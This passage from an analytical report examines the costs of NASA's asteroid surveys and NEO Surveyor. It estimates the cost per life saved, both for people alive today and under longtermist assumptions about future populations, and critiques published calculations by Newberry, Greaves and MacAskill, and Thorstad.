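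By 2010 the estimates were much less certain. SAIC, the contractor that had priced the 2003 options, told the National Research Council that a single infrared space telescope could cost anywhere from $550 million to $1.8 billion. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had put the same telescope at $600–650 million, including five years of operation. The council considered all such early estimates unreliable and did not use them in its conclusions. It described what NASA could do with three annual budgets instead:

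- With $10 million a year, NASA could continue the existing surveys, radar work and some research, but would never reach the 140 m goal.
- With $50 million a year for about four years, it could help to pay for a large telescope on the ground and reach the goal by 2030.
- With $250 million a year for somewhat under a decade, it could reach the goal with surveys that backed each other up, and also test deflection on a real asteroid.

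Actual spending from 2010 to 2019 averaged $48 million a year, almost exactly the middle option, but it started far lower and ended far higher. NASA used the money to keep the old surveys going and to pay for about half of DART. The council had thought such a mission would require the largest budget unless other countries shared the cost. NASA still could not meet the 140 m goal.

The middle option would probably have failed even with steady funding, because it relied on a ground-based telescope. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) later concluded that no existing or planned ground-based telescope could reach the goal. The best of them was the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, then called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, which surveys the sky for many branches of astronomy. Specialists on the project expected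 it to find 50–60% of the 140 m objects in ten years by itself, and about 77% together with other surveys. Even if it searched only for asteroids, it would need several decades to reach 90%.

### NEO Surveyor and the position in 2026

The National Academies therefore recommended an infrared telescope in space, which can detect dark asteroids and measure size much more accurately than a visible-light telescope. NASA had been paying to develop the technology for more than a decade without committing to build the telescope, partly because the project had to compete for money with missions expected to produce more science.

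The expected cost of NEO Surveyor rose steeply in 18 months, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In May 2021, NASA expected the project to cost $896–991 million and launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022, it expected a cost of $1,595 million and a launch no later than June 2028. The auditors blame unstable funding. For example, the project needed $174 million for 2023 and received $90 million, so managers postponed work and later had to renegotiate contracts at an extra cost of $136 million.

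GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, reported in July 2026 that the project's official cost and launch date had not changed. The project had submitted a lower estimate of its development cost, but NASA had not yet finalized it. The project was also short of reserves, and problems with the detectors and a test chamber had used up some of the spare time in the schedule. Engineers had found that they might need three observations of an object instead of two to track its orbit well enough.

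At this price, NEO Surveyor will cost four times as much as the most expensive system in the 2003 study, or more than twice as much after adjusting for inflation. It may need more money, because the mission is planned for five years and reaching the 90% target will take 10 to 12.

Planetary defence received $135.5 million in 2023, two-thirds of it for NEO Surveyor. The programme that runs the ground-based surveys, calculates orbits and funds research had $41 million in 2025.

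By its own estimate, NASA had found about 45% of the objects over 140 m by April 2025. This share depends heavily on the assumed population. The Secure World Foundation reports 11,232 found as of March 2025 and a NASA estimate of up to 25,000 in all, which gives 45%. With the 20,000 that *NEOMOD 3* estimates, the share would be 56%. The auditors' figures for September 2014 differ even more. They gave 10% at the time and 24% in the later report, so comparing the 2014 report with the 2025 one would greatly overstate the progress.

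The surveys gained about two percentage points a year, based on the later report's figures for both dates. At that pace they would reach 90% in the late 2040s, close to NASA's estimate of 2050. Another 25 years at $41 million a year would cost about $1 billion. With NEO Surveyor, NASA should reach 90% between 2038 and 2040, so the extra $1.6 billion mostly buys an earlier finish and better size measurements. Whether that is worth the price depends mainly on the lives at risk from regional impacts.

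Newberry estimates that finding any remaining large asteroids would cost $1.2 billion. This figure has a weaker basis than any of the prices above, because it is an extrapolation from past spending (exactly twice the $600 million) and no engineer has designed a search for that purpose. Greaves and MacAskill use it as an upper limit.

### Which costs to count

NASA's asteroid budget pays for observing time, staff and data processing, but often not for the telescopes themselves. For example, NASA launched the infrared satellite WISE in 2009 to study stars and galaxies, switched it off in 2011, and revived it in late 2013 to search for asteroids under the name NEOWISE. The revived satellite discovered 215 near-Earth objects. NASA had already paid to build the satellite, so the asteroid search added only the cost of running it.

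Leaving out such shared equipment is right for estimating what it cost to add an asteroid search to existing astronomy. It gives too low a figure for a country starting with nothing, or for a different risk where no one has built the instruments yet. The National Research Council estimated the upkeep of Arecibo at about $10 million a year and that of the Goldstone radar in California at probably more. Charging all of it to asteroids from 2002 to 2012 would add at least $220 million, three times the cost of the search. That would be unreasonable, since both sites did much other work, but no share is obviously correct. Even a quarter of Rubin's planned construction cost of $390 million, in 2007 prices, would be more than NASA spent on the search up to 2012.

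Military and foreign contributions are harder to price. One of the main surveys, LINEAR, belongs to a laboratory that works mostly for the US military, and its NASA grants don't cover the full cost of its equipment. Astronomers in about 30 countries help to track objects, many using telescopes that their own governments fund. Both published totals leave out these contributions and count only NASA's spending.

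The cost of deflection is easier to deal with because, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, nobody pays for it unless a survey finds an asteroid on course for Earth. Suppose deflecting an asteroid of 1 to 10 km cost $100 billion, an invented figure. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of needing it this century, the expected cost is $20 million. If governments launched missions whenever the chance of impact reached 10%, they would pay for about ten missions for every asteroid that was really going to hit, and false alarms would raise the expected cost to $200 million. For asteroids over 10 km, with a chance of 1 in 1.5 million, the same $100 billion mission has an expected cost of less than $70,000, or $700,000 with false alarms. An estimate of the share of the risk averted assumes that somebody will pay for deflection, so the expected cost belongs in the calculation, but it is too small to matter for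 extinction risk. NASA pays for tests such as DART, however, whether or not a threat appears.

US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the $71 million comes to about $110 million in 2026 prices. The $600 million comes to about $800 million.

Each row below changes the $71 million in one way only:

| Accounting choice | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in September 2011, with 93% of 1 km asteroids found | −$20 million | $50 million |
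| Add the expected cost of a $100 billion deflection, without false alarms | +$20 million | $90 million |
| Convert to 2026 prices | +$40 million | $110 million |
| Add all upkeep of the two radar sites, 2002–2012 | +$220 million or more | $290 million or more |
| Continue to 2019, without DART | +$280 million | $350 million |
| Continue to 2019, with DART | +$440 million | $515 million |
| Continue to 2023, with DART and NEO Surveyor, using projected budgets for 2020–2022 | +$1 billion | $1.1 billion |

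The total depends most on the end date, which should match the benefit being counted. A calculation that counts only the large asteroids should use about $70 million, or $110 million in 2026 prices, because NASA had found nearly all of them by the time it had spent that much. The totals for 2019 and later make sense only if the benefit includes lives saved from smaller impacts. The totals in the table range from $50 million to $1.1 billion, a factor of 22, while the assumptions about survival and deflection change the estimated benefit a thousandfold.

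## Cost per life saved among people alive today

Government agencies judge asteroid surveys much as they judge road safety, by the deaths they expect to prevent among people alive today. This calculation does not require a view on whether an impact could end humanity or how much future generations matter. By this measure, the search for large asteroids was cheap, costing between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars per life saved. The next telescope will probably cost more than a million dollars per life saved.

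### Expected deaths per year

For each size of asteroid, analysts multiply the number of impacts per year by the number of deaths per impact. They then add up the results:

Expected deaths per year = sum over all sizes of (impacts per year × deaths per impact)

NASA's 2003 study divided asteroids into 26 size classes. By its estimates, asteroids of about 1.6 km hit once every 3.3 million years and kill 10% of a world population of 6 billion. That is 600 million deaths per impact, or an average of 184 a year. Asteroids of about 80 m hit once every 2,800 years and kill 22,500 people on average, which adds 8 deaths a year.

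The result is an average over a very long time, and in nearly every year asteroids kill no one. Only about a quarter of the impacts in the study's land model kill anyone, because the rest happen over the sea or empty land. A blast that kills at least one person happens once in 1,500 years, and one that kills a million once in 70,000 years. The average is useful for comparing ways to spend money, but it is almost no help in predicting what will happen this century.

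### What the 2003 study counted

The team estimated deaths from land impacts by multiplying the area that a blast of each size would flatten by the average density of people on Earth. An 80 m asteroid destroys everything within about 25 km. The land-impact estimate is the most reliable part of the model, because the blast resembles that of a nuclear weapon, which engineers have studied closely.

The team assumed that an impact's worldwide effects would kill 10% of humanity if the asteroid was 1.6 km wide, and no one if it was much smaller. They added ten percentage points for each doubling of the impact's energy, up to 90% of humanity at 10 km.

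The tsunami model, by contrast, counts everyone who lives low enough and near enough to the shore for the wave to reach them, though most of them would survive. The main danger comes from fairly small asteroids, which raise waves a few metres high that run a kilometre or less inland. People can usually escape such waves, but their houses would still be damaged. Based on past earthquake tsunamis, the team thought that perhaps 10% of the people in the flooded zone would die, so it treated the tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage.

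With these models, the team estimated that the Spaceguard Survey would leave about 300 casualties a year in 2008, 17% of them from small land impacts, 53% from tsunamis and 30% from global effects. If only a tenth of the people in the flooded zones died, there would be about 155 deaths a year, more than half of them from global effects.

The team's estimates ranged from 81 to 1,105 casualties. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how large an asteroid must be to harm the whole world, which alone moves the estimate for global impacts from 3 to 695.

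The team recommended a search that would remove 90% of the risk from objects under 1 km, which it calculated would require finding 90% of those over 140 m. The search would also find nearly all the undiscovered large asteroids, so the total would fall below 30 casualties a year.

To compare this with the cost of telescopes, the team took an American value of $6.96 million per life and scaled it down by income to $1.6 million for an average person worldwide. It valued property at 20 years of economic output per head, or $98,000 a person. Cataloguing an asteroid decades ahead would save lives and property because there would be time to deflect it, while spotting one days or months before it hit would save only people who could evacuate.

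In the study's main case, every search system paid for itself in its first year. Even the most expensive, a pair of telescopes costing $417 million, returned 10.6 times its cost in ten years and 112 times in a century.

Those returns are much too high, for a few reasons:

- The study assumes that a catalogued asteroid does no harm at all, which is a share averted of 100%. At Newberry's 5%, the century return falls from 112 to about 6.
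- It values each person in a flooded zone at $1.6 million, as if the wave had killed them. One worked example reaches a first-year benefit of $98 million from 81 casualties a year, which isn't possible without pricing the tsunami casualties as deaths.
- Its spreadsheet corrects future benefits for inflation but doesn't discount them any further. A discount rate of 3% a year would cut a century of steady benefits to about a third.

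With all of these corrections, the most expensive system would roughly break even over a century. If the share averted were 50% instead of 5%, it would still return about ten times its cost. The study's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on deflection and evacuation working far more often than Newberry's placeholder implies.

### What changed by 2017

By 2010 the estimate of the remaining risk had fallen to 91 deaths a year, the figure Open Philanthropy later used. Stokes and colleagues then put it at about 180 a year for 2023. The surveys had kept finding asteroids, so the increase must come from the modelling.

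Instead of one typical asteroid for each size, they simulated nearly 60 million impacts with varying speeds, angles, densities and locations:

| Expected casualties per year | 2003 study, before any search | 2003 study, remaining in 2008 | 2017 update, before any search | 2017 update, remaining in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land impacts | 61 | 51 | 47 | About 9 |
| Tsunamis | 182 (people flooded) | 156 (people flooded) | 3 | Very few |
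| Global effects | 1,011 | 88 | 2,435 | About 170 |
| Total | About 1,250 | About 300 | About 2,500 | About 180 |

Tsunamis now accounted for almost none of the total. An asteroid that explodes above the sea passes little of its energy to the water, and the new model estimated deaths from the depth of the flood instead of counting everyone the water reached. About 40 people a year would be in flooded zones, and 3 of them would die. Stokes and colleagues considered even this an upper bound.

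The estimate of expected deaths from global effects more than doubled because it now counted some asteroids well under 1 km across, and half of those 1 km across, as harming the whole world. A fast or dense asteroid carries more energy than a typical one of the same width, so it can cause global harm at a smaller size. These smaller asteroids are far more common than large ones, so including them adds many expected deaths.

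However, the share of humanity killed at each impact energy still came from the 2003 study. The 60 million simulated impacts did not test that share, which determines nearly all of the total.

Stokes and colleagues valued the remaining harm at $757 million a year, including injuries and property damage. They found that several systems, costing $750 million to $2 billion, would cut casualties from 180 a year to fewer than 80. Over a century, that is roughly 10,000 fewer casualties, at a cost of $75,000 to $200,000 per casualty avoided if every warning prevented all the harm. If warnings prevented 5% of the harm, the cost would be $1.5 million to $4 million per casualty avoided.

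### What the search for large asteroids cost per life

Newberry estimates the average cost of the past search in two ways, one of which leaves extinction out and counts only the deaths from asteroids of 1 to 10 km:

$600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) = about $31,600 per life

The 1 in 5,000 is the chance of such an impact in a century, and the 1 in 20 is the share averted. The 1.9 billion deaths are a quarter of the century's average population of 7.5 billion, based on NASA's 1992 estimate that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity. Newberry compares the result with the value governments place on a life, roughly $9 million, and the cost of saving one through the most effective charities, about $3,500.

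The cost per life saved could be lower than this, because the $600 million includes DART and years of searching for smaller asteroids. The search that found most of the large ones cost about $70 million. However, 1.9 billion deaths is too many for an average impact, since most asteroids over 1 km are only slightly larger than that, and correcting this would raise the cost per life saved. Newberry's inputs imply 380,000 expected deaths per century, whereas the 2017 update implies about 225,000 for asteroids over 1 km.

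| Change to Newberry's calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| None | $31,600 |
| Cost of $70 million | $3,700 |
| 225,000 expected deaths per century | $53,000 |
| Both of these | $6,200 |
| Share averted of 50%, nothing else changed | $3,200 |

Congress and NASA never designed the search for large asteroids with cost per life in mind. With matching costs and benefits, it still saved lives for not much more than the best charities do, even on a pessimistic view of what people could do with a warning. If warnings are worth ten times as much as Newberry assumes, the search was several times cheaper per life saved than those charities.

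### Why the next life costs more

Newberry also estimates the cost of finding any undiscovered asteroids of 1 to 10 km. The chance that one of them hits Earth this century is about 1 in 120,000. At 1.9 billion deaths per impact, that is nearly 16,000 expected deaths. Dividing an assumed cost of $1.2 billion by this number gives about $75,000 per life saved.

This calculation leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning averts the harm, so it isn't comparable with the $31,600. Putting it back gives:

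$1.2 billion ÷ (1/120,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) = about $1.5 million per life

Under Newberry's assumptions, saving the next life costs 48 times as much as the average life saved so far, because the remaining risk is one twenty-fourth of the original and removing it costs twice as much as the reduction so far. Even if removing it cost a quarter of what Newberry assumes, saving the next life would cost 12 times the average.

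Returns fall this steeply because the asteroids that are easiest to see are also the deadliest. In the 2003 study, before any search, about 36 potentially hazardous objects around 1.6 km across accounted for 184 expected deaths a year, or about 5 each. About 8,400 objects around 160 m across accounted for roughly 6 a year in total, assuming a tenth of the people in tsunami zones would die. Finding one of the larger objects therefore did more than 7,000 times as much good as finding one of the smaller ones. The larger objects are also easier to find because they are about a hundred times as bright.

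The study's cost-benefit results show the same pattern, although the published comparison obscures it. Running LINEAR, an existing survey, for ten more years would cost $12.5 million and return 181 times that amount. The $417 million pair of telescopes would return 10.6 times its cost. But for a government that could keep LINEAR running instead, the extra $404 million would bring only about $5.30 of benefit per dollar in the first ten years. Dividing the telescopes' total benefit by their total cost therefore makes them look about twice as good as they are, even before correcting the inflated benefits.

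Supercluster reports that NASA will launch the NEO Surveyor telescope in September 2027. The telescope should reach the 140 m goal around 11 years before the ground-based surveys would on their own. Either search would probably find an asteroid due to hit in 2090 early enough, so the telescope's main benefit is protection from impacts during those 11 years or shortly afterwards.

On the 2017 figures, finishing the search prevents about 100 deaths a year, or 1,100 over the 11-year gap between the two searches. The telescope costs $1.6 billion, so each life saved costs about $1.5 million if every warning averts all the harm, and about $3 million if warnings avert half of it. Dreier (2023) put the gap at 20 years or more, which would roughly halve the cost per life. These estimates leave out the value of measuring asteroids' sizes more accurately and of getting a few weeks' notice of an object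 already on its way.

### How highly a government must value a life

In their *Management Science* paper *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, Palley, Jose and colleagues look for the value of a life at which a telescope becomes worth buying.

The decision tree has more than 200 branches, according to the Darden School of Business, where Asa Palley teaches. Each branch has its own probability and represents one way events could go, depending for example on an asteroid's size and where it hits. The model also counts damage to property and the environment, but the value of a life mattered most.

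The Rubin Observatory is worth its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $3 million. Each threshold is also about what it costs to save a life, after deducting the value of the other damage the telescope prevents.

Both thresholds depend on assumptions about cost and capability that are now in doubt. In the model, NEO Surveyor costs $800 million, about half of what NASA now expects to pay. Doubling the cost at least doubles the threshold, to $6 million or more, because the deduction for avoided property damage stays the same.

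The threshold for Rubin is too low in one respect, because Darden's account has the observatory detecting up to 90% of all asteroids, while specialists on the project expected Rubin alone to detect 50–60% of those over 140 m. But the model also includes the $700 million cost of building and running an observatory that mostly does other astronomy, which pushes the threshold too high. Rubin is now open, so the cost of building it no longer affects any decision, and the remaining choice is whether to keep paying for the asteroid search.

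Palley and colleagues let governments choose the value of a life. Published values range from $45,000 to $18.3 million, depending on the country and the situation. At the American value of $14.2 million, both telescopes are easily worth their cost, even at NEO Surveyor's new price. But an asteroid is far more likely to kill people outside the United States than inside it. If a government scales the value by income, as the 2003 study did, an average life worldwide is worth nearly $3 million in 2026 prices. At that value, Rubin is still worth its cost, while NEO Surveyor would have been a close call at $800 million and is not worth $1.6 billion. The case for NEO Surveyor is much stronger if one thinks it wrong to value poorer people's lives at less.

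### Whether small asteroids are now the main danger

Palley and colleagues also found that asteroids over 500 m now pose a smaller combined threat than those of 140 m or less. Large asteroids are rare, and astronomers know where almost all of them are. Nearly all of the roughly 150,000 smaller ones are undiscovered, and one could arrive with too little notice for anyone to deflect it. The asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was 50 to 60 m wide and flattened 800 square miles of forest. It would have killed millions if it had exploded over New York or Shanghai.

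*Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory’s Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) likewise says that asteroids become a regional danger at 50 to 100 m, and that a useful response needs months to years of warning.

Small asteroids account for most of the chance that an impact will kill anyone. In the 2017 update, the yearly chance of an impact that kills at least 10,000 people is about the same before any search, in 2023, and after a search that meets the 140 m goal. For impacts that kill a million or more, the chance differs by up to a hundredfold across these three cases. The surveys have therefore greatly reduced the risk from the worst impacts, with very little effect on the most likely deadly ones.

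In the 2017 update, all asteroids under 140 m together cause about 3 expected deaths a year, while those over 500 m caused about 2,430 before any search. On these figures, the small asteroids would be the greater threat only if surveys had removed more than 99.8% of the risk from the large ones. The catalogue is 95% complete at 1 km, which falls well short of that, and about 95% of the remaining risk in the update comes from global effects.

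The two analyses can both be right about expected deaths only if the 2017 damage model is badly wrong or almost no large asteroids remain to be found. The second is possible, because the population models are too uncertain to show whether 5% of kilometre-size asteroids are undiscovered or almost none. If almost none are, small asteroids account for most of the remaining risk, which is nearer 10 deaths a year than 180. New telescopes could then save far fewer lives, though the asteroids threatening those lives would be small enough for a spacecraft like DART to deflect.

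### What lobbying might achieve

A donor can't buy a space telescope but might persuade a government to spend more on asteroid defence. *Shallow Report on Asteroids* (Tan, 2022), written for CEARCH, a group that looks for promising charitable causes, estimates that such lobbying averts 1,352 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, or lost years of healthy life) per $100,000. Tan counts a death as 29.3 DALYs, so the estimate comes to about $2,200 per life saved, making lobbying twice as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

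The proposal is to lobby the US government to keep a rocket ready for asteroids that the surveys find late. Tan gives the lobbying a 54% chance of success, a last-minute warning system a 59% chance of seeing the asteroid, and the rocket a 98% chance of deflecting or destroying it. On these estimates, the proposal would remove about 32% of the remaining risk. Tan spent only a week on the research, had low confidence in the findings and warned that they were very sensitive to the costs.

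The benefit estimate has a more serious problem. About nine-tenths of the expected benefit comes from asteroids over 1.5 km wide, but surveys have already found more than 95% of these. Tan assumes that NASA had found 40% of asteroids of every size, which is the share it had found of 140 m objects. The chance of detection is also an average for 50 m and 140 m objects, and the 98% figure for deflection comes from DART and the success rates of ordinary launches. A rocket that could deflect a 140 m asteroid would do almost nothing to one ten times as wide. Counting only asteroids under 1.5 km leaves about 140 DALYs per $100,000, or $21,000 per life.

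The cost estimate is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Tan puts the rocket's cost at only $593,000, partly because the government pays only if the lobbying works, but mainly because Tan thinks government money would otherwise do far less good than a charity's. If the rocket instead cost $1 billion, an invented figure, and a dollar of public money counted the same as a dollar from a donor, the 54% chance of having to pay would bring the proposal's expected cost from $22 million to about $560 million, and the cost per life from $21,000 to about $500,000.

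## Cost per life when future generations count

The costs per life given so far count only people who are alive when an asteroid hits. Extinction would also prevent every later birth, and counting those missing lives as a loss gives very different figures. The main published estimates for past surveys run from $18,000 per life down to a tiny fraction of a cent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how many people will live in the future if an asteroid doesn't cause extinction.

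### Matheny's $2.50 per life-year

Matheny estimated the cost of a hypothetical programme to find dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect any on course for Earth. The programme would cost $20 billion and halve a 1 in 1 million chance of an extinction-level impact. Extinction would prevent 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of future human life, equivalent to a population of 10 billion surviving for 1.6 million years.

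$20 billion ÷ (1/1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶) = $2.50 per life-year

If a life lasts 100 years, the cost is $250 per life. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, repeat the calculation with 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future people and get $400 per life. The results are close because both calculations assume about the same number of future lives.

Both results also assume that an impact of this kind always causes extinction and that the programme prevents half of the harm. If the chance of extinction is instead 1% and the programme prevents 5% of the harm, as Newberry assumes, the cost is a thousand times higher, at $2,500 per life-year or $400,000 per life.

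### Newberry's $18,000 per life

Newberry estimates the value of the search that NASA actually paid for. The extinction case uses objects of 10 km and over, which hit with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million per century:

$600 million ÷ (1/1,500,000 × 1% × 10¹⁴ × 1/20) = $18,000 per life

Newberry calls this a tentative upper bound on how cost-effective the search was, because scientists disagree about whether such an impact could end humanity. The cost per life is 45 times what Greaves and colleagues get with the same 10¹⁴ future people. Newberry's programme is 33 times cheaper than Matheny's, but Newberry's assumptions about impact, extinction and warning are together 1,500 times less favourable.

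The $18,000 per life is surprisingly close to the $31,600 that Newberry gets by ignoring extinction and counting deaths from asteroids of 1 to 10 km. Newberry presents the two figures as results of rival assumptions, but the same search found both sizes of asteroid, so someone who accepts both sets of inputs should add the benefits together. On those inputs, the search saved about 33,000 future lives and 19,000 present ones, at $11,500 each. If the search cost $70 million instead of $600 million, the cost per life is about $1,300.

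Newberry's estimate for the remaining large asteroids contains a mistake that makes further searching look far too cheap. Newberry multiplies the remaining risk of an impact, 1 in 150 million per century, by 10¹⁴ lives to get an expected loss of about 670,000 lives, then divides an assumed cost of $1.2 billion by that loss. The result is just under $1,800 per life, a tenth of the cost per life of the past search, even though the risk has fallen a hundredfold and the cost of searching has doubled.

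The calculation leaves out both the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5% chance that a warning helps. Putting them back gives:

$1.2 billion ÷ (1/150,000,000 × 1% × 10¹⁴ × 1/20) = $3.6 million per life

On Newberry's own assumptions, saving one more future life costs 200 times as much as the average life saved so far, not a tenth as much.

### Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates

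Greaves and MacAskill use asteroid surveys in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* to support the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A programme supports their view only if its effects more than a century from now do much more good per dollar than bed nets.

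They take the cost of the Spaceguard Survey as $71 million and borrow Newberry's 1% and 5%. With the same 1 in 1.5 million chance of impact, the survey reduced extinction risk by about 1 in 3 billion. Dividing that by the 710,000 lots of $100 that it cost gives a reduction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. They then multiply by three estimates of how many people the future holds:

| Expected future population | Lives saved per $100, past search | Cost per life, past search | Lives saved per $100, remaining asteroids | Cost per life, remaining asteroids |
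|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 10²⁴ | 500 million | $0.0000002 | 300,000 | $0.0003 |
| Low estimate, 10¹⁸ | 500 | $0.20 | 0.3 | $330 |
| Restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0.00003 | $3.3 million |

The bottom row repeats Newberry's calculation. The past search comes to $2,000 instead of $18,000 only because Greaves and MacAskill use the smaller total cost. Their figure for the remaining asteroids matches the corrected $3.6 million apart from rounding, so they evidently kept the two factors that Newberry dropped.

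On the restricted estimate, the past search was about twice as good as bed nets, while searching for the remaining asteroids is about 800 times worse. Greaves and MacAskill accept that further asteroid work supports their view only on the two larger estimates.

These figures come from the June 2021 working paper. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has no asteroid calculation of its own and quotes Matheny's $2.50. The paper has since become a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

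### The "fourteen cents" and the $7

One of those editors, the philosopher David Thorstad, is also a leading critic of the argument. He writes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of early asteroid detection at fourteen cents per life saved. The figure also appears in his blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

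Neither working paper contains the 14-cent figure, and Thorstad doesn't show the calculation. It most likely comes from dividing $71 million by 500 million lives, which gives 14.2 cents. But 500 million is the number of lives saved by each $100, not by the whole survey. On the main estimate, the cost per life is about 700,000 times lower. The low estimate gives 20 cents, which is close to 14 and may be why the figure hasn't looked odd to readers. Thorstad's criticism doesn't depend on the error, which makes the claim under attack look less extreme than it is.

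Thorstad's own estimate has a bigger problem. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, grants for the sake of argument that Congress may have been right to fund the survey for the sake of the far future, and puts its cost at about $7 per future life. The inputs are a cost of $70 million, one impact by an asteroid over 1 km every 6,000 centuries, a 1 in 1 million chance that such an impact causes extinction, and 10¹³ future lives. They actually give:

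$70 million ÷ (1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 10¹³) = $42,000 per life

The calculation gives $7 only if it omits the 1 in 6,000 figure. With that included, the survey no longer saves lives more cheaply than bed nets under Thorstad's smallest estimate of the future population, even if every warning prevents extinction. It is still far cheaper per life than bed nets if the future holds 10¹⁸ people. Thorstad's 1 in 1 million figure is also very cautious, since Newberry's inputs imply 40 times as much extinction risk from asteroids, all of it from the largest ones.

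### How many people the future holds

These calculations reach the figure of 10¹⁴ future people in two different ways. Greaves and MacAskill take it from another report by Newberry, who assumes that humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion people born each century. Greaves and colleagues instead assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth stays habitable. That gives the same average, although their calculation counts no future people in the other 99.9% of cases.

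Other evidence on how long humanity might last is just as scattered. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for more than 200,000 years, and one study infers from this that it should last at least another 87,000. The record of other mammal species may be a poor guide, because humans are better equipped to survive disasters and are also the first species able to build things that might kill them all.

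The larger estimates add settlement of other planets and digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Newberry's scenarios multiply a duration by the number of lives that each place could support. The last column applies the reduction of 1 in 3 billion to each, at a cost of $71 million:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives | Lives saved per dollar, past search |
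|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 0.0005 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 5 billion |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10²⁷ |

The cost per life varies by a factor of 10³¹ between the rows, even though they all use the same assumptions about asteroids. By comparison, switching between the two published totals for the survey's cost changes the result by a factor of 8, and varying the assumptions about extinction and warning changes it by a factor of 1,000.

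An expected number is an average over all possibilities, so the biggest scenario that someone takes at all seriously tends to determine it. Suppose the most likely future has 10 billion people per century for a million years. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number of people about a hundred times larger. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the Solar System scenario is enough to reach that figure.

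They also recognise why a reader might not want a decision to rest on such remote possibilities, so they offer the smaller estimates. The restricted estimate assigns the larger scenarios zero probability rather than a cautiously low one, which is hard to defend as a forecast. It makes more sense as a policy of leaving out speculative benefits. That policy is common in cost-benefit analysis, but it makes the answer too low if any of the speculation is right.

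### Risks in later centuries

Preventing extinction this century secures the future only if nothing else ends it soon afterwards. Thorstad argues that estimates such as those above neglect this. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the expected number of future lives is:

Future lives = lives per century × (1 − risk per century) ÷ risk per century

If existential risk were 20% per century, about what several longtermists expect for this century, humanity would last only four more centuries on average. With 10 billion people in each, there would be 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives instead of 10¹⁴.

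The next table applies Thorstad's estimates of the future to the asteroid search, using $71 million for the past search and $1.2 billion for the remaining asteroids. The first row shows the constant risk that would produce the usual 10¹⁴. All the costs count only the future lives that extinction would prevent:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives | Cost per life, past search | Cost per life, remaining asteroids |
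|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | $2,100 | $3.6 million |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | $21,000 | $36 million |
| 1% | 10¹² | $210,000 | $360 million |
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | $5.3 million | $9 billion |

Using 10¹⁴ therefore amounts to assuming that the risk in later centuries will average about 1 in 10,000. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6. Someone who accepts both numbers has to believe that the risk will fall more than a thousandfold and stay low.

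People who are more worried about other dangers should value asteroid surveys less, because saving humanity from an asteroid is worth less if something else is likely to kill everyone in the following century.

Thorstad's main example is a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk from engineered and natural diseases. Under one published model of that risk, the programme costs $18–50 per life-year. If the background risk is 20% per century and the benefit is confined to the present century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000 per life-year. The one-century limit doesn't change the estimate for asteroids, because Newberry already counts only one century of benefit.

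The usual reply, which Ord and others defend, is that humanity is in a "time of perils" in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low, for example because people learn to control dangerous technologies or settle other planets. Thorstad doubts this. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blogger's response, argues that this scenario doesn't have to be likely, because even a small chance of reaching lasting safety leaves a very large expected future.

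The arithmetic supports that reply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. The expected number of future lives is then about 10¹³, nearly all of them in the safe case. Averaging the two risks first gives 18% per century and fewer than 5 × 10¹⁰ expected lives, which is over 200 times too low. Using a single constant rate comes close to assuming that the future will be short. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

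However, nobody has data from which to estimate the 10%. Greaves and colleagues use a 0.1% chance that humanity will survive for a billion years, and they suggest that it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure of an earlier end. But if the risk is constant, it has to be below 1 in 1 million per century to give humanity even that chance, so their estimate also relies on the possibility of lasting safety. Thorstad has shown that the cost per future life depends on a guess about that possibility, and none of the asteroid calculations includes such a guess among its inputs.

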